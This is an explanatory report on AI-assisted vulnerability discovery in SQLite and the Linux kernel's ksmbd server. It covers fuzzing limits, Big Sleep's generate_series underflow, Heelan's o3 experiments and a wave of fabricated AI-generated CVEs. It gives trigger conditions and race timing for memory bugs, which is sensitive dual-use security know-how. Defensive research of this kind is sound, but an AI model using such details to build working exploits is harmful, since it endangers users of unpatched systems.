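# AI-found vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed, mature code such as SQLite and the Linux kernel

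## How mature code is tested, and how a language model searches it

A software vulnerability is a programming error that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. Security researchers have long looked for such errors by reading source code and by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. In recent years they have also used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and some of the most striking finds have been in programs that had already been reviewed and fuzzed for years. Two examples are SQLite, a small database engine built into other programs, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another.

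In 2024, Project Zero, Google's in-house team of vulnerability researchers, announced that an AI agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in SQLite. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding such an error in widely used software. By July 2026, a single model-driven auditing tool had found hundreds of valid bugs, and Tan (2026), in *VEGA*, was asking kernel developers how best to deliver its results. How surprising these findings are depends on what earlier testing could have caught.

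### Memory errors, and why many are harmless

The developers of SQLite and Linux work mostly in C, a language that does little to stop a program from writing to the wrong place in memory. Suppose a C program sets aside a buffer with room for eight numbers, in slots 0 to 7, and reads from a file both a value and the slot to store it in. If the file gives slot 9 and the programmer forgot to check, the program writes past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is there, which is called an out-of-bounds write. If the file gives slot −1, the program writes before the start of the buffer, which is called an underflow. In a use-after-free, the program releases a piece of memory but later uses an old pointer to it, when the memory may hold other data. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of kernel bugs from discovery to repair, attributes roughly 70% of serious vulnerabilities in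 large C and C++ codebases to memory errors.

An attacker can't always exploit the stray write. It may hit unused padding and change nothing, or it may hit a pointer, which can send the program to an address the attacker picked. The attacker needs some influence over the bad value, something worth overwriting nearby, and a way to reach the faulty line with the access they already have. Many real bugs lack one of these. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a flaw in the PDF library Poppler that leads to a use-after-free only after a 32-bit counter wraps around to zero. The demonstration took 12 hours, which made a real attack unrealistic.

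Attackers who target the kernel usually seek local privilege escalation, where an ordinary user of a machine gains full control of it, so a bug that only the administrator can trigger is much less valuable to them. Tso (2026), a kernel developer, complained in *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes* that the automatically found bugs that reach him require administrator rights or a maliciously corrupted disk image.

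A mild symptom can also hide a more serious bug than it suggests. Bai and colleagues studied 6,946 kernel bugs that fuzzing had exposed and developers had fixed. Of these, 26.5% first appeared as something mild, a warning or a hang, and the fixes for 10.8% of that group changed code that matters for memory safety.

### The fuzzing loop

Early fuzzers fed random data to a program. Coverage-guided fuzzers, the kind in general use now, track which parts of the code each input reaches. SAFECode's *Focus on Fuzzing* describes the basic algorithm. The fuzzer starts with a corpus of sample inputs, called seeds. It picks one and mutates it at random, for example by flipping bits or deleting a stretch. It then runs the program on the mutated input and records which code executes. If the input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus for further mutation. Otherwise,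 it discards the input. The fuzzer repeats this process, often hundreds of times a second.

The fuzzer is effective because it keeps inputs that partly succeed. For example, a program might accept only files that begin with a particular four-byte tag. Random guessing would hit the tag about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares the tag one byte at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch. The fuzzer saves the input that got there and has only the next byte to guess, so the search takes thousands of tries instead of billions. The SQLite developers credit American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski, with making fuzzing a useful way to find bugs, starting in 2014. AFL later found a fair number of crashes in SQLite.

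A fuzzer tests only the code its harness reaches, however long it runs. The harness is a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to the code under test, together with the build settings that determine which parts of that code are included. In LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzing library, the entry point is called a "target function". GitHub gives the example of GStreamer, the GNOME desktop's multimedia framework, which had been continuously fuzzed for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GStreamer had two active fuzzers, which together covered around 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

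Fuzzing's other limit is that it detects a bug only when something visibly fails. A write two slots past the end of a buffer often does no immediate harm, so the fuzzer moves on to the next input. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that turns a silent memory error into a crash. The common one for memory errors, AddressSanitizer, places forbidden zones around each buffer and stops the program when it touches one. Programmers can also add assertions, which halt the program when a condition that should hold does not. SQLite's core contains 6,754 of them. They make the engine about three times slower, so the developers leave them out of the version that users run.

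An ordinary fuzzer detects a wrong result only if it causes a crash or a failed assertion, so a database query that returns the wrong rows can pass. Executing a line of code also does not fully test it. In a small constructed example from GitHub, a fuzzer executed one function 1,910 times without trying the only value that makes it divide by zero.

### What SQLite and the kernel go through

Much of the continuous fuzzing of open-source software runs on OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that dates from 2016 and covers more than 1,300 projects. It fetches each project's latest code, fuzzes it, reports failures to the developers and checks whether their fixes worked. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, credit it with finding tens of thousands of bugs, with a near-zero rate of false positives (reported flaws that aren't real). The rate is low because each finding starts with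 an input that made the program fail.

OSS-Fuzz accounts for the smaller part of SQLite's testing. In May 2023 the library had about 156,000 lines of code and some 590 times as much test code. One of its test suites achieves 100% branch coverage of the core, which means it makes every branch instruction go both ways. The suite also meets a stricter standard, MC/DC, which requires each part of a compound condition to affect the outcome. Another suite sends 7.2 million queries to SQLite and rival databases and compares the answers, which catches some of the silent errors that fuzzers miss. Since late 2018 the developers have also run their own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, which mutates the database file and the query together. They report that it runs 500 million cases a day in one place and a billion in another. The setup they describe, with 16 cores each running 400 cases a second, would run about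 550 million a day.

SQLite's developers say OSS-Fuzz no longer finds old bugs in SQLite, only an occasional new one in recently written code. This is good evidence that those fuzzers, with those harnesses, can find no more old bugs, but weaker evidence that none remain. The 100% test coverage figure applies to the core in its default configuration and excludes extensions such as full-text search.

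The kernel is harder to fuzz. Programs use it through system calls, which are requests such as "open this file" or "listen on this connection", and many calls make sense only with the result of an earlier one. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, therefore generates short programs made of system calls, using templates in which experts have specified what each call expects. *SYSYPHUZZ* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fuzzer's routine. When a program reaches new kernel code, syzkaller reruns it to check that the result wasn't due to chance timing, trims it to a shorter version that still reaches that code, adds the shorter version to the corpus and mutates it about 100 times. When no such work is waiting, syzkaller mutates an old program 99% of the time and builds one from scratch the other 1%.

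Since 2017, the syzbot service has run syzkaller around the clock on hundreds of virtual machines and mailed the results to kernel developers. *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller* (Nogikh and Wang, 2026) reports more than 14,000 findings on the public mailing lists. Ren and colleagues, who count differently, report over 17,000 unique bugs, more than 6,000 of them fixed. *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) reports around 1,500 new bugs a year.

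Yet fuzzers have barely tested some parts of the kernel. Before recent work by Nogikh and Wang, syzbot covered 12% of the code for USB devices. Device drivers make up most of the kernel, and Bai and colleagues point out that testing them may require hardware that the testers do not have. Some bugs appear only when two processors perform operations in a particular order, so an input can trigger a bug once and then run a thousand times without triggering it again. According to the *KCOV* page of the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's coverage tool skips interrupts, the scheduler and locking by default because coverage there does not depend reliably on the input.

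Even within the code a fuzzer covers, some blocks run far more often than others. Ren and colleagues ran syzkaller for 72 hours, starting from syzbot's accumulated corpus, and counted how often each block executed. The most frequently executed 5% of blocks each ran more than a million times, while the least frequently executed 5% each ran fewer than 30 times. A modified fuzzer that concentrated on the rarely executed blocks found five bugs that syzbot had missed.

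### Fuzzed, audited, old

Each of these words can apply to a program without the others. "Fuzzed" properly describes a function in a particular build, but people apply it to whole projects, so GStreamer could be called fuzzed even though four-fifths of its code was unreached. "Audited" means that somebody read the code with security in mind. An audit produces no coverage map, so it is hard to know afterwards how closely anyone looked at a given function, or whether anyone looked at it at all.

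Old code has not necessarily been fuzzed. DjVuLibre, a library for a document format popular around 2000, was installed by default with Ubuntu's document viewer, which put it on millions of machines. The OSS-Fuzz build did not include it, and GitHub's researchers found a critical vulnerability in it. Old projects also take in new code. SQLite is more than two decades old, but the flaw that Google found in 2024 had not yet appeared in an official release.

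New code in a mature project has had little of the testing that gave the project its reputation. *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025) reports that half of syzbot's bugs took more than 51 days to discover and a quarter took more than 291. These figures exclude bugs that syzbot has not found.

### Two ways to use a model

In some uses of language models, the fuzzer still does the searching. Nogikh and Wang have a model read kernel source and write seed programs aimed at poorly covered regions. The fuzzer starts from these seeds, and a crash is still the proof of a bug. The seeds raised USB coverage from 12% to 19%, and seeds of this kind have led to more than 150 new bugs across the kernel.

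In code reading, the model looks for vulnerabilities directly in the source code. A person or a script puts code into the prompt, perhaps one function and everything it calls, with a note on what an attacker controls, and the model writes a report of possible vulnerabilities. The code is never run, so this method needs no harness, sanitizer or particular hardware, and the analysis can cover a rare ordering of events that random testing would almost never produce. However, whoever picks the code has already done part of the search, and the prompt may leave out a check elsewhere in the program that makes the supposed bug impossible. A flaw reported this way is only a candidate until someone confirms it.

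Conventional static analysis, in which a program checks source code against fixed rules, has long had the same problem. Bai and colleagues note that the first stage of a whole-kernel analysis can produce tens of thousands of candidates. SQLite's developers report that they have introduced more bugs while silencing compiler warnings than static analysis has found.

In an agent, software called a scaffold gives the language model tools, typically for searching and opening source files and for running the program on an input the model has written. The model works in a loop: it guesses where an error might be, reads the relevant functions, writes a test, runs it and uses the output to decide what to try next. Google's SQLite agent worked like this, with a source browser and a debugger. When one of its tests failed because the build lacked a module, it searched the source for another module it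 could use.

An agent makes far fewer attempts than a fuzzer, but it has a reason for each one and can finish with an input that crashes the program. Like a fuzzer, it cannot crash code that is missing from its build, though it can read that code, and it needs sanitizers and assertions just as much to detect silent errors. A run is the agent's whole search, from prompt to final report, and two runs with the same prompt can reach different results.

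The methods also differ in cost. Kilian and Ingram argue that continuously scanning large codebases with the strongest models is too expensive for most projects, and that scanners relying on agents alone often send developers many false reports. Both work at Google and were announcing a new AI agent in OSS-Fuzz that writes patches for the bugs the fuzzers find, so they had a reason to speak well of fuzzing.

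## Big Sleep and the SQLite buffer underflow

Google's vulnerability-finding agent began in mid-2023 as Project Naptime. Its developers at Project Zero said they hoped to nap while it did their work. By autumn 2024 it had become Big Sleep, a collaboration between Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In early October it found the SQLite buffer underflow, which the team announced in November.

### Project Naptime

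Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) described in June 2024, gives a language model roughly the tools that a human researcher would use. With a code browser, the model can view a function by name and list the places that refer to it. A Python interpreter lets it do exact arithmetic and build complicated inputs. A debugger runs the target program, compiled with AddressSanitizer, on an input and can pause at a chosen line to show the values of variables. The model uses a fourth tool, a reporter, to declare success or give up. When it declares success, the scaffold checks that the program crashed, so a persuasive but wrong explanation doesn't count.

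The developers had hoped a model would try several ideas within one run, but this proved very inefficient. They instead started several independent runs and used the automatic check to discard the failures.

Google's Project Zero tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. Meta had given each model the source file of a small C++ program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to reply with the input alone, without writing out any reasoning. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. On the buffer overflow tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's paper and 1.00 with Naptime.

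That twentyfold gain compares a single answer with the best of ten runs. When Glazunov and Brand allowed one attempt each, Meta's prompt scored 0.02 and Naptime scored 0.71, so the tools and the room to reason account for most of the improvement. The gain was smaller on a harder set of tests, which asked for a crash from memory corruption. Some of these tests had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed that solution, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model behind the later SQLite find, scored 0.22 in one run with Naptime, compared with 0.27 with Meta's prompt on programs with the same sanitizer. The tools helped this model only over repeated runs, and with 20 attempts each, it scored 0.58 with Naptime and 0.32 with Meta's prompt.

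Glazunov and Brand did not think the results showed that models could do real security research. Each test program was small, was certain to contain a bug, and took its input at an obvious place. In a large program, much of the work is deciding where to look and what an attacker could control.

### Starting from recent changes

In its first large trial of Big Sleep on real software, Google Project Zero used variant analysis, which gives the agent a known, fixed bug and has it look for similar ones. Attackers kept exploiting variants of bugs that developers had already patched, so fuzzing was evidently missing some of them. The team also thought that variant analysis suited a model better than an open-ended search, because an earlier bug gives it a definite theory to test. Project Zero picked SQLite because a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated security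 systems, had found a null-pointer dereference there, and it wanted to see if Big Sleep could find something more serious.

The researchers collected recent commits (recorded changes to the source code) and removed the trivial and documentation-only ones by hand. In the prompt, they gave the agent a commit's message and its diff (a line-by-line listing of the changes) and asked it to search the current code for related problems that the change might have left unfixed. Google did not say it limited the commits to security fixes, so the search seems to have been looser than strict variant analysis.

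### A column numbered −1

The bug was in generate_series, a SQLite extension that presents a sequence of numbers as a table. For example, a query can select the numbers from 1 to 10, each as its own row. This is a virtual table, which means that code computes its rows on request.

Before SQLite runs a query on a virtual table, it gives the table's code a list of the query's conditions, so that the code can work out which ones will narrow the search. Each condition refers to its column by number. In generate_series, "start" is column 1, "stop" is column 2 and "step" is column 3. The function that reads the list, seriesBestIndex, subtracts 1 from the column number to get a position in a small array, so conditions on "start", "stop" and "step" go in slots 0, 1 and 2.

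A query can also set a condition on the row ID, a number SQLite uses to identify a row. The row ID is not an ordinary column, so SQLite gives it the special column number −1. All code that handles column numbers has to allow for this, but seriesBestIndex did not. Given a condition such as "row ID equals 1", it subtracted 1 from −1 and wrote to index −2, two slots below the start of the array.

The array was on the stack, the area of memory where a function keeps its working variables. The effect of the stray write depended on the compiler and its settings. In Google's tests, the memory just below the array held a pointer to the condition the function was examining. The write replaced the lower 32 bits of that pointer, and the function used the damaged pointer on its next pass through the list. Google judged this likely to be exploitable but did not present a working attack.

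An attacker would also have needed a way to submit the query. SQLite's developers argue that few applications are exposed to bugs of this kind, because the SQL (the language of database queries) normally comes from the application itself. They know of only two programs that deliberately run SQL from anonymous strangers, the Chrome and Safari browsers, and both run it inside a sandbox. They add that anyone who can run arbitrary SQL can already tie up a machine with a valid query that uses a great deal of computing resources, so a bug that only crashes the database gives that person no significant new ability. The overwritten pointer might have let an attacker do more than crash the database, but only in an application that accepted outsiders' SQL and included generate_series.

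### From a vague idea to a crash

Google published excerpts from one successful run. The run started from a large commit that changed how SQLite handles conditions shared between the two sides of an OR in queries on virtual tables. The agent summarised the change reasonably well, then guessed that any remaining vulnerability would be in two functions of the query planner, the part of SQLite that decides how to carry out a query. At this stage it suspected only "incorrect constraint handling", not a specific error.

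After reading more of the code, the agent adapted a test that came with the commit and ran it in the debugger. The test failed because it used a module called tcl, which Google's build lacked. The agent recognised the problem, looked for virtual tables that the build did include, and chose generate_series from the several it found. In other cases, the researchers saw the model use generate_series without looking anything up. They concluded that it was drawing on existing knowledge of SQLite, and remarked that it seemed to know a lot more about the program than they did.

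A few steps later the agent had a query that reached the planner function it suspected. That function called seriesBestIndex, and the program stopped at one of SQLite's assertions, which were enabled in this build. The assertion required the slot number to be between 0 and 2. The agent had been looking for a bug in the planner and had found a different one in the extension. Google's researchers compared this to human research, in which understanding one bug often leads to another that is only loosely related.

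The agent explained the problem much better once it had a crash to examine. It listed the column numbers, noted that the row ID is numbered −1, and worked out that a condition on the row ID would produce the forbidden value. It then wrote and ran a one-line query with such a condition, and the same assertion failed. The researchers considered the agent's summary of the bug almost ready to send to SQLite. The developers fixed the bug on the day Google reported it, before it appeared in an official release.

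### Google's attempt to find it by fuzzing

The final query was so short that Google's researchers asked why fuzzing had not already produced it. They found that the existing harnesses could not have reached the bug. OSS-Fuzz built SQLite without generate_series, and a second harness used an older version of seriesBestIndex that did not have the error. SQLite's developers had published settings for running the fuzzer AFL on the same command-line program that Big Sleep tested. Those settings could have exposed the bug, but few people appeared to use them.

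The researchers then tried to rediscover the bug with AFL. They followed SQLite's own fuzzing instructions, used the command-line program as the target, and checked that the starting inputs contained "generate_series" and "rowid". After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. They tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the necessary words to the dictionary from which AFL builds its mutations. They concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very close to the crashing input.

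This is partly because SQLite rejects most randomly changed SQL queries as syntax errors. Coverage is also a poor guide here, because a condition on "start" and a condition on the row ID take the program through much the same lines of seriesBestIndex and differ in the number that those lines handle. AFL therefore gets little sign that it is getting closer to the bug.

The test was small, though. SQLite's developers describe a fuzzing setup with 16 processor cores, which would use 150 CPU-hours in less than ten hours. Their fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, was also written for SQLite, while Google's researchers admitted that AFL is not the most suitable tool for a text format like SQL. The result shows that a general-purpose fuzzer was unlikely to find this bug in a short time, even with the extension in the build, but not how an SQL-aware fuzzer would have done. The Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer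 written for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent at finding vulnerabilities.

In 2015 Michal Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer AFL, described using it on SQLite, where it was then quite effective at finding bugs. The Big Sleep team said AFL seemed to have reached a natural saturation point on SQLite after years of such fuzzing. The team called its own results minor compared with the advance AFL had brought, but suggested that an agent might find a different set of vulnerabilities.

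### New code and old code

Years of fuzzing could not have found this bug, because the faulty version of seriesBestIndex was new and the older copy in the second harness did not have the error. The common account of an AI finding what years of testing had missed is therefore misleading. In *Six Bugs That Never Existed*, Voss takes the find as proof that 100% test coverage does not make code correct. That is true in general, but the bug is a poor example because it was in an extension, outside SQLite's core, and SQLite's 100% figure does not apply to extensions.

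SQLite's developers had also helped the agent by writing the assertion, which specified exactly what the slot number had to be. The agent only needed to find a query that violated it. Without the assertion, the stray write might have gone unnoticed, although AddressSanitizer can catch errors of this type. The assertion would have helped a fuzzer in the same way if the fuzzer had reached the function.

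Google did not publish the number of commits it tried or the number of runs that found nothing, so the success rate cannot be calculated. The case does show that a 2024 model with suitable tools could find and explain a real memory error that SQLite's developers had not known about. The team called its results highly experimental.

Two years earlier, a person had found a SQLite bug that had been in the code since 2000. The developers fixed it in July 2022, and it is listed as CVE-2022-35737 (a CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability). An array overflows when a program passes a string of more than two billion bytes to certain C functions in SQLite. According to the developers, neither an SQL query nor a corrupt database file can trigger the bug. The fuzzer dbsqlfuzz mutates only those two inputs, so it could have run for years without reaching it. The bug is also an exception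 to the developers' statement that every vulnerability reported in SQLite requires the attacker to supply either SQL or a database file.

The 2022 bug, which humans found, lasted more than two decades in code that many people had used and studied. Big Sleep's bug never reached a release. Based on age alone, the 2022 bug is better evidence of what long testing can miss.

### A flaw that attackers already had

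Big Sleep's next publicly known SQLite case was in released code. Google announced in *A summer of security* (July 2025) that the agent had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw that only attackers had known about. Joyce (2025), who heads Google's threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

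The flaw concerns aggregate terms, the parts of a query that compute values such as totals and counts. A query could contain more of these terms than SQLite had allowed for, so their number didn't fit in the space that stored it and SQLite kept only part of it, an error called integer truncation. SQLite's developers say that this might cause SQLite to read past the end of an array, and that an attacker would first have to get their own SQL into an application. They fixed the flaw on 27 June 2025 and released the corrected version, 3.50.2, the next day.

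A Google spokesperson gave the fullest account of the discovery in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown vulnerability but could not identify it. The group passed its few clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce added that a person doing this would have had to pore over two versions of the source code. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues were, so outsiders cannot judge how much the clues had narrowed the search before Big Sleep began.

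The official record is more modest than the publicity. Google's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) credits the find to Vlad Stolyarov of the company's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". It rates the flaw's severity as high, one step below critical, and the complexity of an attack as high. It also says the flaw could lead to memory corruption, which is worse than the stray read that SQLite's developers describe.

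In some ways this is a stronger case than the first. The error was in the core SQLite source file that handles expressions, and Google lists every version before 3.50.2 as affected. SQLite's fuzzers had evidently not led to a fix, even though an SQL query is enough to trigger the bug. But the case is weaker evidence of what an agent can find unaided, because Google's analysts already knew a vulnerability existed and had some clues to it. The attackers had found it first, by means Google has not described.

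### What SQLite's developers say about AI reports

By 2026 SQLite's developers were receiving large numbers of bug reports from people using AI. On 17 May, Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator and lead developer, announced a separate forum for reports from AI agents, fuzzers and static analyzers because he wanted to keep the existing forum for human users (Hipp, 2026, *Forum split*). SQLite's *About This Forum* attributes the change to an increase in low-quality reports, many about insignificant problems in rare situations. The developers did not want ordinary users to wade through an "avalanche" of them.

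A few days later, the developers added a file called AGENTS.md to the source code, with instructions for AI agents and the people who run them. Under these instructions, the project does not accept code written by agents, but it does accept their bug reports if they include a test case that reproduces the problem (Willison, 2026, *sqlite AGENTS.md*). An agent may also suggest a fix to illustrate the report, and the developers may then write their own version. In June, Mariani asked how the project wanted to handle flaws found by AI, and Hipp pointed to this file (Mariani, 2026, *Process for AI discovered vulns*).

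Many of the reports led to fixes. SQLite (2026) described the changes in version 3.53.3, released on 26 June, as fixes for problems "mostly coming from AIs", and used the same phrase for version 3.53.4, released on 24 July. The notes for the two patch releases before 3.53.3 had attributed the reports to users. The notes omit how many problems there were and whether any of them threatened security. According to Voss, the developers described a huge rush of AI-aided reports after the release of version 3.53.0 in April. By August the reports had become fewer and increasingly insignificant.

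SQLite's developers had complained about security reports long before this. They say people run fuzzers on open-source programs and request CVEs for whatever they find, because they gain prestige or money according to the number and severity of the CVEs credited to them. In the developers' view, most of these CVEs describe real bugs, but few describe real vulnerabilities.

In July 2026, CVEs began to appear for SQLite bugs that did not exist. Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, reported on 29 July that security analysts had begun writing to him about them. He said there were many dozens and that a random sample had not turned up a valid one. The Linux company SUSE had run many of them through Anthropic's Claude, which labelled them fabricated. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, examined a batch for the security firm JFrog. Some cited code that was missing from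 the versions they named or unrelated to the supposed flaw, and the inputs offered as proof caused no crash. The US government's National Vulnerability Database had nevertheless rated them critical. The account that published them had posted 55 reports on SQLite and other software in a matter of days, and The Next Web reported that JFrog found 54 of them to be fabricated.

SQLite's own list of CVEs now marks six of these as apparent AI hallucinations. According to Hipp, MITRE, the non-profit that had issued the identifiers, never contacted SQLite's developers about them. By 4 August, MITRE had withdrawn them after complaints from others. A forum user suggested that SQLite apply for the right to issue its own CVEs, as curl and the Linux kernel had done. Hipp looked at the procedure and replied that he already had enough process in his life.

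## OpenAI's o3 and the use-after-free in the Linux file server ksmbd

In spring 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tried a much simpler method than Big Sleep's on the Linux kernel. He put a few thousand lines of source code into a prompt, sent it to OpenAI's o3 model a hundred times and read the answers. The model had no tools, so it could not run anything. In May, Heelan (2025) reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that o3 had found a real use-after-free that was new to him, in a later round with more code in the prompt. The bug requires two network connections to be active at once, and he knew of no earlier public account of a language model finding one like it.

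### Sessions and users in ksmbd

ksmbd is a file server inside the Linux kernel. It implements SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share folders over a network. Because it runs in the kernel, a memory error in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

ksmbd has been part of the Linux kernel since version 5.15, released in 2021. Mišetić (2023), in *Linux Kernel Unauthenticated Remote Heap Overflow Within KSMBD*, called it still relatively new and noted that most Linux distributions did not build it in or enable it by default. According to *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025), by the security firm Doyensec, the developers removed the "experimental" label in version 6.6, but ksmbd is still not on by default.

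A client logs in to ksmbd by sending a "session setup" request. The server records the login in a session, which contains a pointer, `sess->user`, to a user object with the account's details. When the server handles later requests, such as a file write, it uses this pointer to find the user. The protocol also lets a client attach a second connection to an existing session, which is called binding. The server handles requests in several threads, so it can process two requests from the same session at the same time.

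### The bug Heelan already knew

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand. When o3 came out, he used the bugs he had found as a quick test of the model. He published figures for one of them, CVE-2025-37778, a use-after-free in the code for Kerberos logins. Kerberos is a system in which a trusted server confirms users' identities.

The bug occurs when the server handles a new Kerberos login on a session that is already valid. The function `krb5_authenticate` frees the old user object, then calls a second function meant to check the login and store a new user object. If that function fails, it can return without storing anything, which leaves the session with a pointer to freed memory that the caller of `krb5_authenticate` then uses. The vulnerability tracker Intruder lists affected kernels from version 5.15 onwards, so the bug apparently dates from when ksmbd was added to the kernel.

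Heelan thought this bug made a good benchmark because it was neither trivial nor extremely hard to find. Finding it required working out how a session becomes valid, noticing that the second function can return early, and locating code that later uses the old pointer. This took little knowledge of the rest of the kernel. Heelan estimated he could explain the whole code path to a colleague in ten minutes.

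### One command, a hundred runs

Heelan wanted the test to resemble an automated scanner that worked through ksmbd one command at a time. He gave o3 the handler for the session setup command and the functions it calls, to a depth of three. He also included the code that reads a request from the network, chooses a handler and closes the connection afterwards. Without that code, o3 would have had to guess how the data structures were set up, which he expected to cause more false reports. The input came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

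In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, Heelan told the model to look for use-after-free bugs caused by dangling pointers, which are pointers to memory the program has released, and to check its reasoning carefully to avoid false positives. In other parts of the prompt, he explained what ksmbd does and what an attacker might control, and asked the model to report nothing rather than something false. Heelan, who compared writing this wording to saying a prayer, had not tested whether any of it helped.

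o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of 100 runs. In 66 runs it concluded that the code contained no bug, and Heelan counted the remaining 28 reports as false positives. He did not explain why these numbers add up to 102. The first two are counts of runs and the third is a count of reports, so the other 26 runs may have produced 28 false reports. By these figures, 8 of 36 reports were correct, a precision of 22%.

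Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan described o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test, but the true ratio could be quite different because the counts, 8 and 3, are so small. He did not say how many false reports either Claude model produced.

### The whole set of commands

Heelan next gave o3 the handlers for all of ksmbd's commands at once. If that worked, a scanner could submit whole files without first deciding which functions belonged together. The code, mostly from `smb2pdu.c`, came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens, including the connection code. He again ran the prompt 100 times, and o3 found the Kerberos bug once.

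In the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar bug, CVE-2025-37899, in the handler for the logoff command. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, but he did not publish how many runs reported the new bug or how many reports he read in total, so the share of runs that found it is unknown. Willison (2025), in a widely read post under the same title, wrote that o3 had found the new bug in 1 run out of 100, but Heelan gives that figure only for the Kerberos bug.

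The logoff handler waits for unfinished requests, marks the session as expired, releases the user object and sets the pointer to null, a value that means it points to nothing. With one connection this is safe. But o3's report pointed out that the handler waits only for requests on its own connection. If a second connection shares the session, events can unfold like this:

| Step | Connection 1 | Connection 2 | User object |
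|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle | Starts a write request and looks up the shared session | In use |
| 2 | Receives a logoff request and finds nothing else running on connection 1 | Still handling the write | In use |
| 3 | Releases the user object | Still handling the write | Released, but the session still points to it |
| 4 | Has not yet cleared the pointer | Reads the user through the session's pointer | Used after release |
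| 5 | Sets the pointer to null | May still hold the old address | Released |

If step 5 comes before step 4, connection 2 finds a null pointer, and the kernel can crash. In the order shown, another part of the kernel may already have reused the memory, so connection 2 can read or change data unrelated to the user. o3's report claimed that this could let an attacker run any code in the kernel, but Heelan's post does not demonstrate such an attack. The official description in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), involves the same cause but a different request on the second connection, a session setup that is trying to bind to the session.

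ksmbd's developers had already repaired timing bugs in this handler. In one earlier fix, Namjae Jeon, ksmbd's maintainer, wrote that logoff should wait for requests on every connection, not only the current one. By o3's account, the version Heelan tested did not do so.

Another fix, for CVE-2024-50086, addressed a race between logoff and session setup by adding a lock and a reference count to the session, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-50086 Detail*. A reference count records how many threads are using an object, so that the program releases it only when the last one has finished. The user object had no such count, and o3's report identified this as part of the problem. The commits for both earlier fixes credit reports from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, so outsiders had already closely examined how logoff behaves when several operations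 run at once.

### Two steps where one was needed

The new report also revealed a mistake in Heelan's own fix for the Kerberos bug. The first patch, committed on 15 April 2025, set `sess->user` to null immediately after freeing the user object. This works if only one thread is using the session, because a failed login leaves a null pointer and the code that runs next checks for null before it reads the user's details.

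The logoff handler already cleared the pointer this way and was still vulnerable. It frees the object and clears the pointer in separate steps, and another thread can read the pointer between them. Even if both steps happened at the same instant, a thread that had already copied the old address would keep using it.

Heelan knew that session binding let two connections share a session. Jeon had credited him in an earlier fix with reporting a different race that depended on this, but Heelan did not think of it when he fixed the Kerberos bug. He then reread o3's reports on that bug. Some contained the same mistake he had made, while others noted that session binding made the fix inadequate. He wrote that, in theory, he would have done a better job with o3's help. He was less sure that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice the problem, given how many of them were wrong.

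The remaining flaw received its own identifier, and OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025) attributes it to the gap between the two steps. Heelan's second patch removes the release from `krb5_authenticate`. When a Kerberos login succeeds, the server now checks whether the session already has a user. If it doesn't, the server stores the new user object. If it does, the server compares the two users and refuses the login if they differ. Whether or not they match, it keeps the old object and discards the new one, which no other thread has seen.

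Heelan's patch of 25 April for the logoff bug deletes the four lines that freed the user object and cleared the pointer to it, and adds no code. The object stays with the session, so it is still intact when a request on another connection uses it. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, merged this patch and the second Kerberos fix together.

Anyone who had copied only the first Kerberos patch still had a vulnerable server. A developer who brought the fixes to openEuler, another Linux distribution, noted that the first "still has issues" and applied the second.

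*VulInstruct* (2025), a paper on teaching language models to detect vulnerabilities using rules drawn from past fixes, includes the first Kerberos patch as an example. It derives the rule that a program should clear a pointer immediately, in one indivisible operation, when it releases the memory. The patch does not follow this rule, and following it would still not protect a thread with its own copy of the address. A model that learned from this example could approve the mistake Heelan made.

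### What the human contributed

Heelan chose a server in which he had already found bugs, and he told o3 which kind of bug to look for. For the first experiment, he also limited the code to a call depth of three because that was what the Kerberos bug required. The 8% hit rate therefore applies to code that was known to contain a bug and included everything needed to understand it. A scan of unfamiliar code would have no known bug on which to base the depth.

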